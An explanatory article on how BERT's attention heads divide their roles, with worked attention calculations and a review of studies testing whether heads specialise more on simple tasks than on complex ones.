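# How BERT's attention heads divide their work on simple and complex tasks

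## What an attention head does, and what the claim says

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns a text into lists of numbers, which a small classifier can use to predict whether a review is favourable or whether two questions ask the same thing. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes, contains 144 attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head determines which words to draw information from and what to take from them. Researchers have matched some heads with roles, such as attending to the previous word or linking a verb to its object. One claim is that the heads keep to separate roles when a task is simple and share roles when it is complex. Whether that is true depends partly on what "share" and "simple" mean, because each word has several readings that do not always agree.

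### From text to vectors

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues analysed for *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), about 8% of words were split into several tokens. Two special tokens mark the layout of the input. A classification token, CLS, comes first in every input, and a separator token, SEP, ends each text, so an input of two texts has a SEP between them. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) points out that these markers give every task the same input format. CLS is meant to represent the whole input, according to *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* (Jo and Myaeng, 2020). For a task such as sentiment, the classifier normally receives only the numbers BERT has computed for CLS.

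Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, which twelve layers rewrite in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Only the heads move information between tokens, so context can affect a token's vector only through these 144 heads.

Training has two phases. In pretraining, Google's researchers hid some of the tokens in books and English Wikipedia and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage follows another. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of one or more tasks. Neither phase assigns a job to any head. *Logion* (2023), a paper that applies BERT to ancient Greek texts, calls it perhaps surprising that heads specialise in grammatical relations, because nothing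 in the training objective explicitly encourages it. The order of the phases matters for the claim because heads acquire roles in pretraining, before anyone has chosen a simple or a complex task.

### One head, worked through

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, give the computation in its standard form. Let $X$ be a table with one row per token. The head has three learned matrices, which turn each row into a query, a key and a value:

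$$Q = XW^Q,\qquad K = XW^K,\qquad V = XW^V$$

$$A(X) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one token resembles the key of the other. The head divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In BERT-base that length is 64, so the divisor is 8. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that this scaling keeps the softmax from shrinking the gradients used in training. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total for the row, so each token's weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output for a token is the weighted sum of all the value vectors.

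This example follows one head as it updates "cakes" in the sentence "Maria baked two cakes", leaving out CLS and SEP. The numbers below are invented. Keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2, and values have two entries, to keep the sums short. The query for "cakes" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 2) |
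| baked | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (3, 1) |
| two | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (1, 0) |
| cakes | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 4) |

The exponentials add up to 26.53, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is roughly (2.3, 1.4). Repeating the calculation for the other three tokens, each with its own query, completes a four-by-four grid of weights.

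Three quarters of the attention from "cakes" goes to "baked". Someone who saw this pattern in many sentences might label the head as linking objects to their verbs, or as attending two words back. Both labels fit this sentence, so it isn't enough to show which is right. Attention weights show which words a head draws from, but not how much each one adds to the result. The weight from "cakes" to itself is only 0.10, yet "cakes" supplies 0.4 of the 1.4 in the second entry, because its value vector is long.

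### Why heads look like separable parts

A layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads end to end, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and multiplies them by an output matrix $W^O$ with 768 rows and 768 columns. The first 64 numbers only ever meet the first 64 rows, the next 64 meet the next 64 rows, and so on. If $W^O_h$ stands for the block of rows that belongs to head $h$, the product falls apart into a sum:

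$$[A_1(X);\ldots;A_{12}(X)]\,W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h(X)\,W^O_h$$

In the example, suppose the first column of the head's block is (0.5, −1). The head then adds 2.3 × 0.5 − 1.4 × 1 = −0.25 to the first number in the layer's output for "cakes". If the other heads together add 0.75, the total is 0.5 with this head and 0.75 without it.

So each head has its own weights and makes its own contribution. Its three input matrices and its block of the output matrix each hold 49,152 weights, for a total of 196,608. Together, the 144 heads account for about 28 million of the model's 110 million parameters. Kadem and Zheng say this modular design is why experimenters can switch off one head while the others keep working.

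The heads' outputs form a simple sum only within one layer. The layer adds that sum to its input vector, rescales the result and sends it through the feed-forward network. The next layer computes all its queries and keys from the output. Removing a head in layer 3 therefore changes the input to all 108 heads in layers 4 to 12, and some of those heads may make up for the loss. So heads that are wired separately do not necessarily work independently. For this reason, Kadem and Zheng warn against assuming that removing one part has the same effect whatever else is present.

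### Six tasks

Two of the studies closest to the claim use six tasks in total. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, QQP, MRPC and QNLI, one at a time. Li and colleagues trained it on SST-2, AG News, QQP, QNLI and MNLI together. All but AG News belong to GLUE, a standard set of English language understanding tests. The accuracies below come from Li and colleagues' jointly trained model with all its heads in place, so there is none for MRPC.

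| Task | Texts | What goes in | What comes out | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 2 | 92.05% |
| AG News | one | a news item | its topic | 4 | 94.50% |
| QQP | two | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not | 2 | 87.64% |
| MRPC | two | two sentences from the news | paraphrase or not | 2 | – |
| QNLI | two | a question and a sentence | whether the sentence contains the answer | 2 | 90.26% |
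| MNLI | two | a premise and a hypothesis | entailment, contradiction or neither | 3 | 83.91% |

### The claim

No published paper appears to state that BERT's heads take separate roles on simple tasks and share them on complex ones, or to have ranked tasks by complexity and then counted each head's roles. Kadem and Zheng describe a "division of labor" among heads that emerges in training without supervision, but they do not connect it with task difficulty. The contrast is best treated as a hypothesis of unknown origin, though studies with other aims provide some relevant evidence.

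The claim has some appeal because the number of heads is limited. A task that needs ten kinds of information can use a separate head for each, leaving most of the 144 heads free, but a task that needs several hundred kinds would force some heads to handle more than one kind.

This reasoning has two gaps. First, predicting hidden words across all of Wikipedia surely makes more varied demands than sorting film reviews, so if heads are crowded, pretraining has probably crowded them already, whatever the later task. Second, training may just as well give several free heads the same role as give them separate ones, in which case a simple task would go together with more sharing.

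### What "shared" can mean

By sharing, Pande and colleagues mean that a single head takes on several roles, which makes it a multi-role head. They give two reasons to expect this. First, some roles naturally overlap. Grammatically related words are often adjacent, so a head that attends to neighbouring words will also capture many grammatical relations. Second, a head might attend to two distinct relations, such as verb to object and adjective to noun. Jo and Myaeng similarly ask whether a head's output helps to predict several linguistic features or just one.

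Two or more heads can also perform the same role, so that one can replace another. These are called redundant heads, though each may still have only that one role.

Li and colleagues instead study whether a head that matters for one task also matters for another. A head that matters for both is task-shared. We can't infer a head's roles from whether it is task-shared. A head that only attends to the previous word could be useful for all six tasks in the table, and a head with three roles could be useful for only one.

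The hypothesis therefore makes three separate predictions. As tasks become more complex, there should be more multi-role heads, more redundant heads, and more task-shared heads. Each prediction could be true without the others. The one about task-shared heads is awkward to state because sharing a head takes at least two tasks, so complexity would have to be a property of a pair of tasks.

### What "simple" can mean

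The six tasks differ most visibly in whether they involve one text or two. To judge a film review, BERT needs only the review, whereas in MNLI information has to pass from the premise to the hypothesis. But "simple" may also refer to the linguistic job within a task. Finding the verb that goes with an object involves one relation, while a full parse needs every relation in the sentence at once. When Clark and colleagues tested heads one by one, they found that certain heads matched particular relations well, but they did not claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

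Under a third reading, a task's complexity is the number of operations that must be done in sequence to reach an answer. This works for artificial tasks, where a researcher can write down the whole procedure, but nobody can do that for MNLI. The most convenient measure is accuracy, on the assumption that a model scores higher on simpler tasks. Jo and Myaeng instead use the number of possible answers as a rough sign of difficulty.

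Two of these readings happen to agree on the five tasks with accuracies, since both one-text tasks score higher than all three two-text tasks. The number of classes does not fit this pattern, because AG News has the most classes and also the highest accuracy.

The agreement between accuracy and number of texts is also fragile. Li and colleagues rebuilt AG News as a two-text task, in which the model receives two news items and predicts whether they share a topic. When trained alongside QNLI, BERT-base scored 94.13% on the original and 94.46% on the paired version. Accuracy hardly changed, even though the paired version has twice as many texts per input and half as many classes.

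Jo and Myaeng's own results show that the number of possible answers can be a poor guide to a task's difficulty. They fed the outputs of BERT-base's twelve best heads to a simple classifier. It reached 73.1% accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It reached only 65.1% on a test with two possible answers, whether someone had replaced a noun or a verb, where guessing would give about 50%. A study that calls one task simpler than another therefore needs to say how it measures simplicity, since a different measure may reverse the order.

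### The nearest published work

Three recent papers come close to the claim but vary something other than task complexity. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) sounds closest because it relates the emergence of specialised heads to "sample complexity", but this term refers to the amount of training data, not the difficulty of a task. In the paper's main simplified model, heads specialise through abrupt transitions governed by the amount of data.

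Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, study complexity itself, but of text rather than tasks. The two are separate, since a task as simple as classifying sentiment can be done on a page of Kant, while a delicate inference may involve only two plain sentences. They built a score for how complex a sentence's meaning is from the attention patterns of BERT-base, without fine-tuning it. For part of the score, they compare each head's attention map with those of earlier heads and mark it down if it is nearly a copy. They assume that complex text engages more heads that do not duplicate one another. If the same were true of tasks, it would contradict the part of the claim about redundant heads.

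Their own test gave the assumption little support. The score ranked sentences by Hegel and Kant above sentences from simple stories in 88.80% of pairs with the redundancy part and 88.76% without it. The redundancy part helped somewhat more on isolated terms of one or two words, raising accuracy from 80.25% to 82.32%.

The most direct challenge comes from a task far simpler than any in GLUE. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, trained a model with a single layer of 16 heads on strings of 0s and 1s, with 2s mixed in as noise. The model had to output one token if a string held more 1s than 0s and another otherwise, then end the sequence. The researchers constructed a single head that can do this with vectors of just one entry.

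About half of the heads each learned the whole task. When Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the output of one such head, it gave the right answer on more than 98% of the test strings. Around 40% of the heads did about as well as chance, and a few fell in between. If simple tasks led to separate roles, each head should have learned a different part of the task.

The heads were not simply interchangeable in the working model, though. With only one head switched on and the model's own output layer in place, accuracy stayed at 50% for every head but one. The heads were redundant for the counting itself, but the output layer weighted them unevenly because it also had to combine them to produce the token that ends the sequence.

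This model had no pretraining and no later layers, and its heads used vectors of two numbers, compared with 64 in BERT, so the result may not hold for BERT. It is still a clear case of many heads learning the same role on a very simple task, which counts against the view that simplicity alone keeps roles apart.

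## Heads that track single grammatical relations

The best evidence that BERT's heads have separate roles dates from 2019 and 2020, when several groups compared BERT's attention with existing grammatical analyses of sentences. They found heads that closely match one grammatical relation, but no head that recovers the structure of a whole sentence. This resembles a division between simple and complex tasks if matching a single relation counts as simple and producing a full parse counts as complex, but how closely depends on how the researchers scored heads and which heads they reported.

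### Scoring a head

A dependency parse links every word but one to the word it depends on, its parent. In "Maria baked two cakes", the parent of "cakes" is "baked", and the relation is direct object. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark and colleagues treated each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word it attended to most as the head's prediction, ignoring CLS and SEP. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they summed the attention going to the pieces and averaged the attention coming from them. They tested every head both from word to parent and from parent to word.

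Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write this kind of score as a formula. Let $E$ be all the pairs $(i, j)$ in a corpus that stand in the relation, and $A[i]$ the row of attention weights from word $i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\{(i,j)\in E : j=\arg\max A[i]\}|}{|E|}$$

If a corpus has 200 direct objects, and 170 of them attend most to their verb, the head scores 85%.

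The formula uses only the words in the relation, so a head that links objects to verbs and also adjectives to nouns can score as high on objects as a head that only links objects to verbs. A high score is therefore evidence that a head has a role, but not that this is its only role.

### One link, then six

Clark and colleagues ran the test on Wall Street Journal articles. The table below applies their results to the sentence "The baker has sold her small cakes". For each link, it lists the best head, that head's accuracy on the relation across the articles, and the accuracy of the best rule based only on position, such as "the parent is the next word". Head 8-10 is head 10 in layer 8.

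| Word | Parent | Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | baker | determiner | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| baker | sold | subject | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| has | sold | auxiliary | 4-10 | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| her | cakes | possessive | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| small | cakes | adjective | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| cakes | sold | direct object | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |

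To find the verb that "cakes" belongs to, we need only the row of head 8-10's attention weights for "cakes". Suppose that "cakes" gives 0.6 of its attention to "sold", 0.1 to "her" and less to every other word. The head's prediction is then "sold", which is correct. The best position rule for objects picks the word two places to the left, which is "her". This sentence therefore distinguishes a head that links objects to verbs from one that attends two words back. "Maria baked two cakes" does not, because its verb is two words before "cakes". Head 8-10 is 86.8% accurate and the position rule is 40.0% accurate, so the head usually finds the verb even when it is not two words to the left.

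This head also seems to do little when there is no object to link, which makes it about as close to a dedicated head as anyone has found in BERT. Words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP in this head. Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to SEP is a way for a head to do nothing, because from layer 5 onwards small changes in that attention barely affect BERT's predictions.

Other relations have less specialized heads. For a noun that modifies another noun, as in "apple cake", the best head scored 70.4% and the position rule 70.2%. Only nine different heads are best at the 14 relations in the study's results. Head 4-10 is best at four, including auxiliaries and adjectives. For all four, the best position rule picks the next word, so some of the head's accuracy may come from word order.

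Finding all six links in the sentence takes five heads, since head 4-10 supplies two of them. Someone must also choose which head to consult for each word, which requires already knowing most of the grammar. Even with the right choices, the procedure would get all six links right only about 24% of the time if errors were independent.

Coreference fits the claim less well, because it is a fairly hard task that a single head can still do well. It involves connecting a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. Clark and colleagues describe it as more challenging than syntax, with links that usually span a longer distance. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word, and 69% for a small system of hand-written rules.

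### Whole trees

No single head came close on complete sentences. The best, 7-6, found the right parent for 34.5% of words, while always guessing the next word gave 26.3%. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier, or probe, to combine all 144 heads while BERT itself stayed fixed:

$$p(i\mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

Here $p(i\mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. Each head gets two learned weights, one per direction, for 288 in all. This probe found 61% of parents. A second version let the weights depend on the two words, so it could use mainly the determiner head for a pair like "the" and "cat". It found 77%.

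Part of that 77% comes from the words. A probe that used the words and the distance between them, but no attention, reached 58%. The word-sensitive probe fell to 30% when it used attention from a BERT with mostly random weights, so the trained attention also contributes a good deal.

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) asked the same two questions about BERT-large, which has 384 heads. Their first method links each word to the word it attends to most and checks each link separately. Their second method uses attention weights to score the links between words, then finds the tree with the greatest total weight that connects all the words, starting from the word at the top of the correct parse.

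The first method again found heads that specialise in one relation. The best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for a position rule and 12.9% for the best head in a BERT-large with random weights. For subjects, the figures were 60.7%, 40.4% and 16.8%. For adjectives and adverbs, the best heads only just beat the position rule. The second method was given the top word of each sentence, but its best trees were still not much better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour. Htut and colleagues concluded that some BERT heads track particular relations well, but no single head tracks them all.

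### Properties in few heads and in many

Jo and Myaeng studied each head's output rather than its attention pattern. For each of ten linguistic properties, they trained a separate simple classifier on the 64 numbers that each head produces for CLS, using 100,000 training sentences per property. This method can miss a head like 8-10, whose effect appears at the object and may not appear at CLS.

In BERT, a few heads in the middle layers were best at detecting whether the subject was singular or plural and whether two clauses had been swapped. Most heads in the upper layers could detect swapped neighbouring words or a replaced noun or verb. Information about sentence length and parse-tree depth was strongest in the lower layers and weakened from the middle layers up.

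Difficulty does not explain which properties are concentrated. The four detection tasks all have two possible answers, so their accuracies are comparable. With BERT-base's twelve best heads combined, Jo and Myaeng's classifier scored:

| Property | Where it sits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| number of the subject | few heads | 88.2% |
| swapped clauses | few heads | 74.6% |
| swapped neighbouring words | most upper heads | 88.3% |
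| replaced noun or verb | most upper heads | 65.1% |

The easiest and the hardest of the four are both widespread.

Jo and Myaeng's results on whole tasks look more favourable to the claim. The most useful heads for SST-2, which has one text, were concentrated in the top layers, while those for the paraphrase task MRPC were scattered across the model. But the most useful heads for a third task, rating how similar two sentences are, formed two clusters, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, so the two sentence-pair tasks did not share a pattern. Scatter also does not show how many roles each head has, because a hundred heads could all supply the same clue about a paraphrase.

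Jo and Myaeng asked whether individual heads combine different kinds of information. For each head, they averaged accuracy separately on three syntactic properties and five semantic ones, and found that heads good at one group tended to be good at the other. They took this as a sign that heads handle both. A simpler explanation is that some heads pass more information of every kind to CLS. The grouping is also questionable, because they count subject number and clause order as semantic here after describing both as more or less syntactic earlier in the paper.

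### Picking the winner

Each of these results is the accuracy of the best head out of 144 or 384, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. Suppose every head had a true accuracy of 30% on some relation and the heads' errors were independent. The best of 144 heads would then be expected to score about 42% on 100 examples and about 34% on 1,000.

Htut and colleagues' random model gives a rough idea of this effect's size, since its scores also come from the best head. The highest score among its 384 heads was 12.9% on direct objects and 22.2% on clausal subjects, as in "What she baked sold well". Every score they report for clausal subjects is a multiple of 1/27, so they probably had only 27 cases, which would make it easier for a head to score well by chance.

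Luck cannot explain the strongest specialized heads, though. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads using 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and tested them on different sentences. A single head still scored 84.9% on objects, compared with 39.2% for the position rule, and 95.2% on determiners, compared with 56.5%. Small margins, such as the 0.2 points for noun modifiers, are more doubtful.

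Researchers can also raise the heads' scores by changing which answers count as correct. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed some grammatical conventions to suit BERT, which raised their combined score for subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%. Clark and colleagues accepted "'s" as the possessive word where the standard annotation marks the possessor. Both groups disclosed their changes, which are linguistically reasonable but make the heads appear to match grammatical relations more closely.

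Listing only the best head for each relation hides how close the runner-up was, a larger problem that would remain even with unlimited data. Limisiewicz and colleagues examined the other heads too and found that several often divide a relation. One head linked adjectives to nouns up to two words away, and another linked them over longer distances. Direct objects showed a similar split. Averaging up to four heads raised accuracy on subjects from 62.7% to 76.0%.

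Some heads also track more than one relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues selected up to four heads for each of twelve relations in each of two directions. They could have used 96 different heads but used only 48, and some of these served adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners. Clark and colleagues also saw signs of redundancy, since heads in the same layer often had similar attention patterns. "The direct-object head" is therefore shorthand for the head that does best on direct objects, though other heads may also track them and that head may track other relations.

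### Why a tree takes more heads

Even if every specialist were perfect, the step from one relation to a tree would not support the claim that heads share roles on complex tasks. A tree is a larger target than a relation, but in these tests the attention was the same whether researchers checked it against one link or all six. Head 8-10 kept its single role when they moved on to the full sentence. If five specialists together produce the tree, each still has a separate role on the complex task.

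Testing the claim would mean changing BERT's task and checking whether the heads change. Htut and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind. They fine-tuned BERT-large separately on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and on MNLI, where it compares two texts. The best score for direct objects fell from 86.4% before fine-tuning to 84.2% after CoLA and 83.0% after MNLI, while the best score for determiners stayed above 95%. After MNLI, the best score for adverbial clauses rose from 26.6% to 34.5%. The best score for clausal subjects also rose, from 48.1% to 63.0%, but this is a gain of only four cases out of 27.

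Overall, the two-text task changed the specialist heads little, which counts mildly against the claim. But Htut and colleagues reported only the best score for each relation, and that score might have stayed the same even if a different head had taken over or the same head had picked up another role.

Work since 2019 has confirmed that some heads specialize in single relations, although *Attention Head Specialization* reports that these heads form in small BERT models only when there is enough training text. The contrast between relations and trees has received less support. Limisiewicz and colleagues recovered 37.2% of syntactic parents from one head of English BERT and 52.0% from 48 heads chosen relation by relation, but using the same eight heads for every relation recovered 51.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from using several heads, and choosing them separately for each relation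 added less than a percentage point.

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, studied multilingual BERT, which also has 144 heads. For each pair of words, they multiplied the attention weights in the two directions, then combined the results into a tree. The best single head beat a chain linking each word to the next in all 18 languages they tried. In English it recovered 47% of links, compared with 36% for the chain, but in French, Italian and Chinese it led by only one percentage point.

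After the model was fine-tuned to parse, one head recovered 71% of the links in English. That figure comes from the same sentences used for training, so it might be lower on new ones, and results for Japanese and Chinese did not improve at all. Still, the English result shows that training can put most of a parse tree in a single head.

This result gives the claim some support, since a head that covers most relations after training on a complex task could count as a multi-role head. But Ravishankar and colleagues had no simpler task for comparison, and they trained the model to produce exactly these trees. Attending to a word's parent, whatever the relation, could also count as a single role, so the head could have one role or several dozen, depending on how finely we divide them.

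## Heads labelled with several roles at once

A head that scores high on one relation may also have other roles. To detect them, researchers have to test the same head for several roles and allow it more than one label. An early survey of BERT's attention patterns allowed almost no head to have two labels. Pande and colleagues later tested each role separately and found heads with several roles on all four of their tasks, including SST-2, the only task with a single text as input. This is evidence against the claim that different heads handle different roles on simple tasks. But some of the labels probably describe the same behaviour, and the score used to assign them depends on the length of the input.

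### One type per map

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks. They plotted each head's attention on each input as a square map, with a row and a column for every token, and found five recurring patterns.

| Pattern | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|
| vertical | mainly to CLS and SEP |
| diagonal | to the previous or next token |
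| vertical and diagonal | a mix of the two |
| block | to tokens in the same text, when the input has two texts |
| heterogeneous | no fixed structure, varies with the input |

They labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to estimate how common each pattern was on up to 1,000 examples per task. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the hand-labelled maps. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

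Each map received exactly one label. The mixed class allows for one combination, but a head that attends to the next word and also links subjects to their verbs would count only as diagonal. Kovaleva and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns. The candidates had diagonal maps, and the researchers could not tell the two roles apart because related words in English are so often neighbours.

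Kovaleva and colleagues expected linguistic roles to be in the heterogeneous class, whose share ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. Both are paraphrase tasks with two texts, and SST-2, which uses single texts, fell between them, so the number of texts does not explain the difference. They stress that these shares are upper bounds, since a map with no obvious pattern may have no linguistic role.

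### A separate test for every role

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande and colleagues started from the role instead of the map. For each role and each token, they listed the other tokens that a head with that role should attend to. They call this list a sieve:

- **Local:** the tokens up to two places away, plus the token itself, which usually makes five.
- **Syntactic:** every token that a dependency parser links to the current one.
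- **Block:** the tokens in the same text.
- **Delimiter:** CLS and SEP.

The sieve bias score compares a head's average attention to the tokens in the set with its average attention to all tokens. For head $h$, role $f$, token $t$ and input $I$, with $S$ as the token set:

$$\beta_h^f(t,I)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S}\alpha_h(t,s)\,/\,|S|}{\sum_{t'\in I}\alpha_h(t,t')\,/\,|I|}$$

The attention from a token always adds up to 1, so the bottom half is just $1/|I|$. If $m$ is the share of attention that lands in the set, the score is therefore

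$$\beta = \frac{m\,|I|}{|S|}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role. In a later summary, Pande and colleagues interpret a score of 5 as five times the attention an even spread would give.

The invented head that updated "cakes" in "Maria baked two cakes" gave 0.76 of its attention to "baked", the only token in the set for direct objects, so its score for that role is 0.76 × 4 / 1, or about 3.0. The local set contains "baked", "two" and "cakes", which together received 0.90, so its score is 0.90 × 4 / 3, or 1.2. The local set received more attention but scored lower because it covers three of the four tokens.

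Pande and colleagues pretrained their own BERT-base on Wikipedia and part of Project Gutenberg, then fine-tuned it separately on QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2. For each task, they ran 1,000 inputs from the test set through the model, which gave every head 1,000 scores per role. They assigned a head a role if a one-tailed test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that its mean score for that role was 3 or less. They chose 3 because it was the smallest whole number above the average of all the scores, about 2.8. The four tests for each head were independent, so a head could have all four roles or none.

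They preferred a test to a plain average because a head's scores vary widely between inputs, and a few very high ones can inflate the mean. The test protects against a lucky sample of inputs, but a head that performs a role only occasionally can still pass. With 1,000 inputs, a head passes once its mean exceeds 3 by about a twentieth of the standard deviation of its scores. If a head scored 1 on 900 inputs and 26 on the other 100, its mean would be 3.5 and the cutoff would be about 3.4. It would get the role despite doing nothing unusual on 90% of the inputs.

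Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, which Pande and colleagues took as a sign that the test separates heads clearly. But with a sample of 1,000, clear results are likely even if many heads have means near 3.

### Several roles on a simple task

On average across the four tasks, 73.43% of heads (about 106 of the 144) had the delimiter role, and only 9.37% (13 to 14 heads) had no role. Among the syntactic heads, 70.9% were also local, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% depending on the task. Block heads overlapped little with local or syntactic ones.

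For a closer look, Pande and colleagues divided the four roles into nine, with separate entries for CLS and SEP and for subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs. One head in layer 7 of the QNLI model had eight of the nine. Another head in the same layer had only one, attention to SEP. (They number the layers from 0, so this is the eighth of twelve.)

Heads with several roles were most common in layers 5 to 9 for SST-2, as they were for the sentence-pair tasks QNLI and MRPC. SST-2 is the only one of the four tasks that uses a single text, and it has the highest accuracy of the three in Li and colleagues' jointly trained model, so it is the simplest by either measure. Its multi-role heads therefore contradict a strict version of the claim, in which each head keeps to one role on a simple task, unless most of the extra labels are spurious.

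A weaker claim, that complex tasks produce more multi-role heads, could still be true. Pande and colleagues give averages and ranges for the overlaps, but not the total number of multi-role heads for each task. SST-2 has one fewer possible role than the sentence-pair tasks, because its input has only one text and so it cannot have block heads. A raw count of labels per head would therefore be biased towards the sentence-pair tasks.

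Unlike the other tasks, QQP had more of its multi-role heads in the early layers. MRPC is also a paraphrase task with two texts, so the type of task cannot be the reason. The amount of training data may be part of the reason, since QQP has about 400,000 examples and MRPC has 5,800. Kovaleva and colleagues also found QQP unusual. Fine-tuning changed the attention maps most in the last two layers on their other six tasks, but not on QQP. However, MNLI has even more data than QQP and followed the usual pattern, so the amount of data cannot be the only reason.

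### What fine-tuning changed

Pande and colleagues compared average scores before and after fine-tuning in three groups of four layers. The scores barely changed in the early and middle groups. In the last group, the block score rose. The delimiter score fell, mostly because heads attended less to SEP. They concluded that the last layers were learning to attend to the text in general, without favouring any grammatical relation.

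This suggests that the heads acquired most of their roles in pretraining. Three of the five layers where multi-role heads were concentrated are in the middle group, which fine-tuning barely changed. All four models also started from the same pretrained BERT, which would explain why the results for SST-2 are so similar to those for QNLI and MRPC.

Few heads in the last two layers had several roles on any task, even though fine-tuning had the most effect in the last layers. In the last three layers, delimiter heads were often the only labelled heads. Other heads there may have taken on roles that were not among the nine. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for some of these roles and found heads that attended more to nouns and direct objects after fine-tuning on MRPC, QQP and RTE (a small inference task), and more to negation words after QNLI. But the attention to such words was negligible compared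 with the attention to CLS and SEP.

QQP had more multi-role heads in the early layers than the other tasks, which is odd if fine-tuning left those layers almost unchanged. One possible reason is that Pande and colleagues scored each model on its own task's inputs, and a head with identical weights can score differently on pairs of short questions than on sentences from film reviews. An average over four layers may also hide changes in single heads that cancel out. Running the same sentences through all four models would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the text. Htut and colleagues did roughly this when they parsed the same sentences with BERT-large after fine-tuning it on CoLA and on MNLI, and the best heads changed little.

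### Two labels for neighbouring words

Pande and colleagues attribute the large overlap between local and syntactic heads to the fact that syntactically related words are often close together. A head can therefore receive both labels without responding to grammar. Across heads and inputs, the rank correlation between local and syntactic scores ranged from 0.73 on SST-2 to 0.85 on MRPC.

The position rules in *What Does BERT Look At?* show roughly how close these words are to their parents. For subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs, a rule that always picks the same position in the local set finds 40% to 68% of parents, and the other positions in the set would add more. The directions also match, since Pande and colleagues found that subject heads mostly overlapped with heads that attend to the next tokens, and object heads with heads that attend to the previous ones.

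An earlier study by the same group, *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2020), used the same ratio but excluded neighbours, counting only grammatical partners more than two places away. On the same four tasks and two translation tasks, far fewer heads passed the threshold of 3 for distant partners than for neighbours, and this held at every threshold from 1 to 5. So most of the grammatical labels in the 2021 study may depend on words that happen to be close.

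A few heads seem to follow longer links. Kovaleva and colleagues used 473 short sentences in which annotators had marked the participants in an event, such as the buyer and the goods in a sale. They left out pairs of words less than two tokens apart. In pretrained BERT, two of the 144 heads stood out, with an average top weight of about 0.2 on these links. By comparison, dozens of heads have syntactic labels.

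In their 2020 study, Pande and colleagues also tested how much BERT depends on attention to distant tokens. They trained versions in which every head could attend only to tokens within two places or within six. In some of the six-place versions, the heads also shared their query and key matrices, so all twelve heads in a layer attended in the same way and differed only in what they passed on.

| Version of BERT | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI |
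|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 83.7 |
| two places either side | 89.75 | 90.05 | 88.3 | 80.6 |
| six places either side | 90.65 | 90.46 | 89.0 | 81.15 |
| six places, all layers share | 87.8 | 86.5 | 72.1 | 67.6 |
| six places, all but the last two layers share | 91.16 | 90.4 | 88.45 | 80.7 |

Restricting every head to the nearest neighbouring tokens lowered scores by between 0.9 and 3.1 points. Information can still travel further than that, because each of the twelve layers can move it two places, for a total of 24. Scores fell least on QQP, so even here the one-text task, SST-2, was not the least affected.

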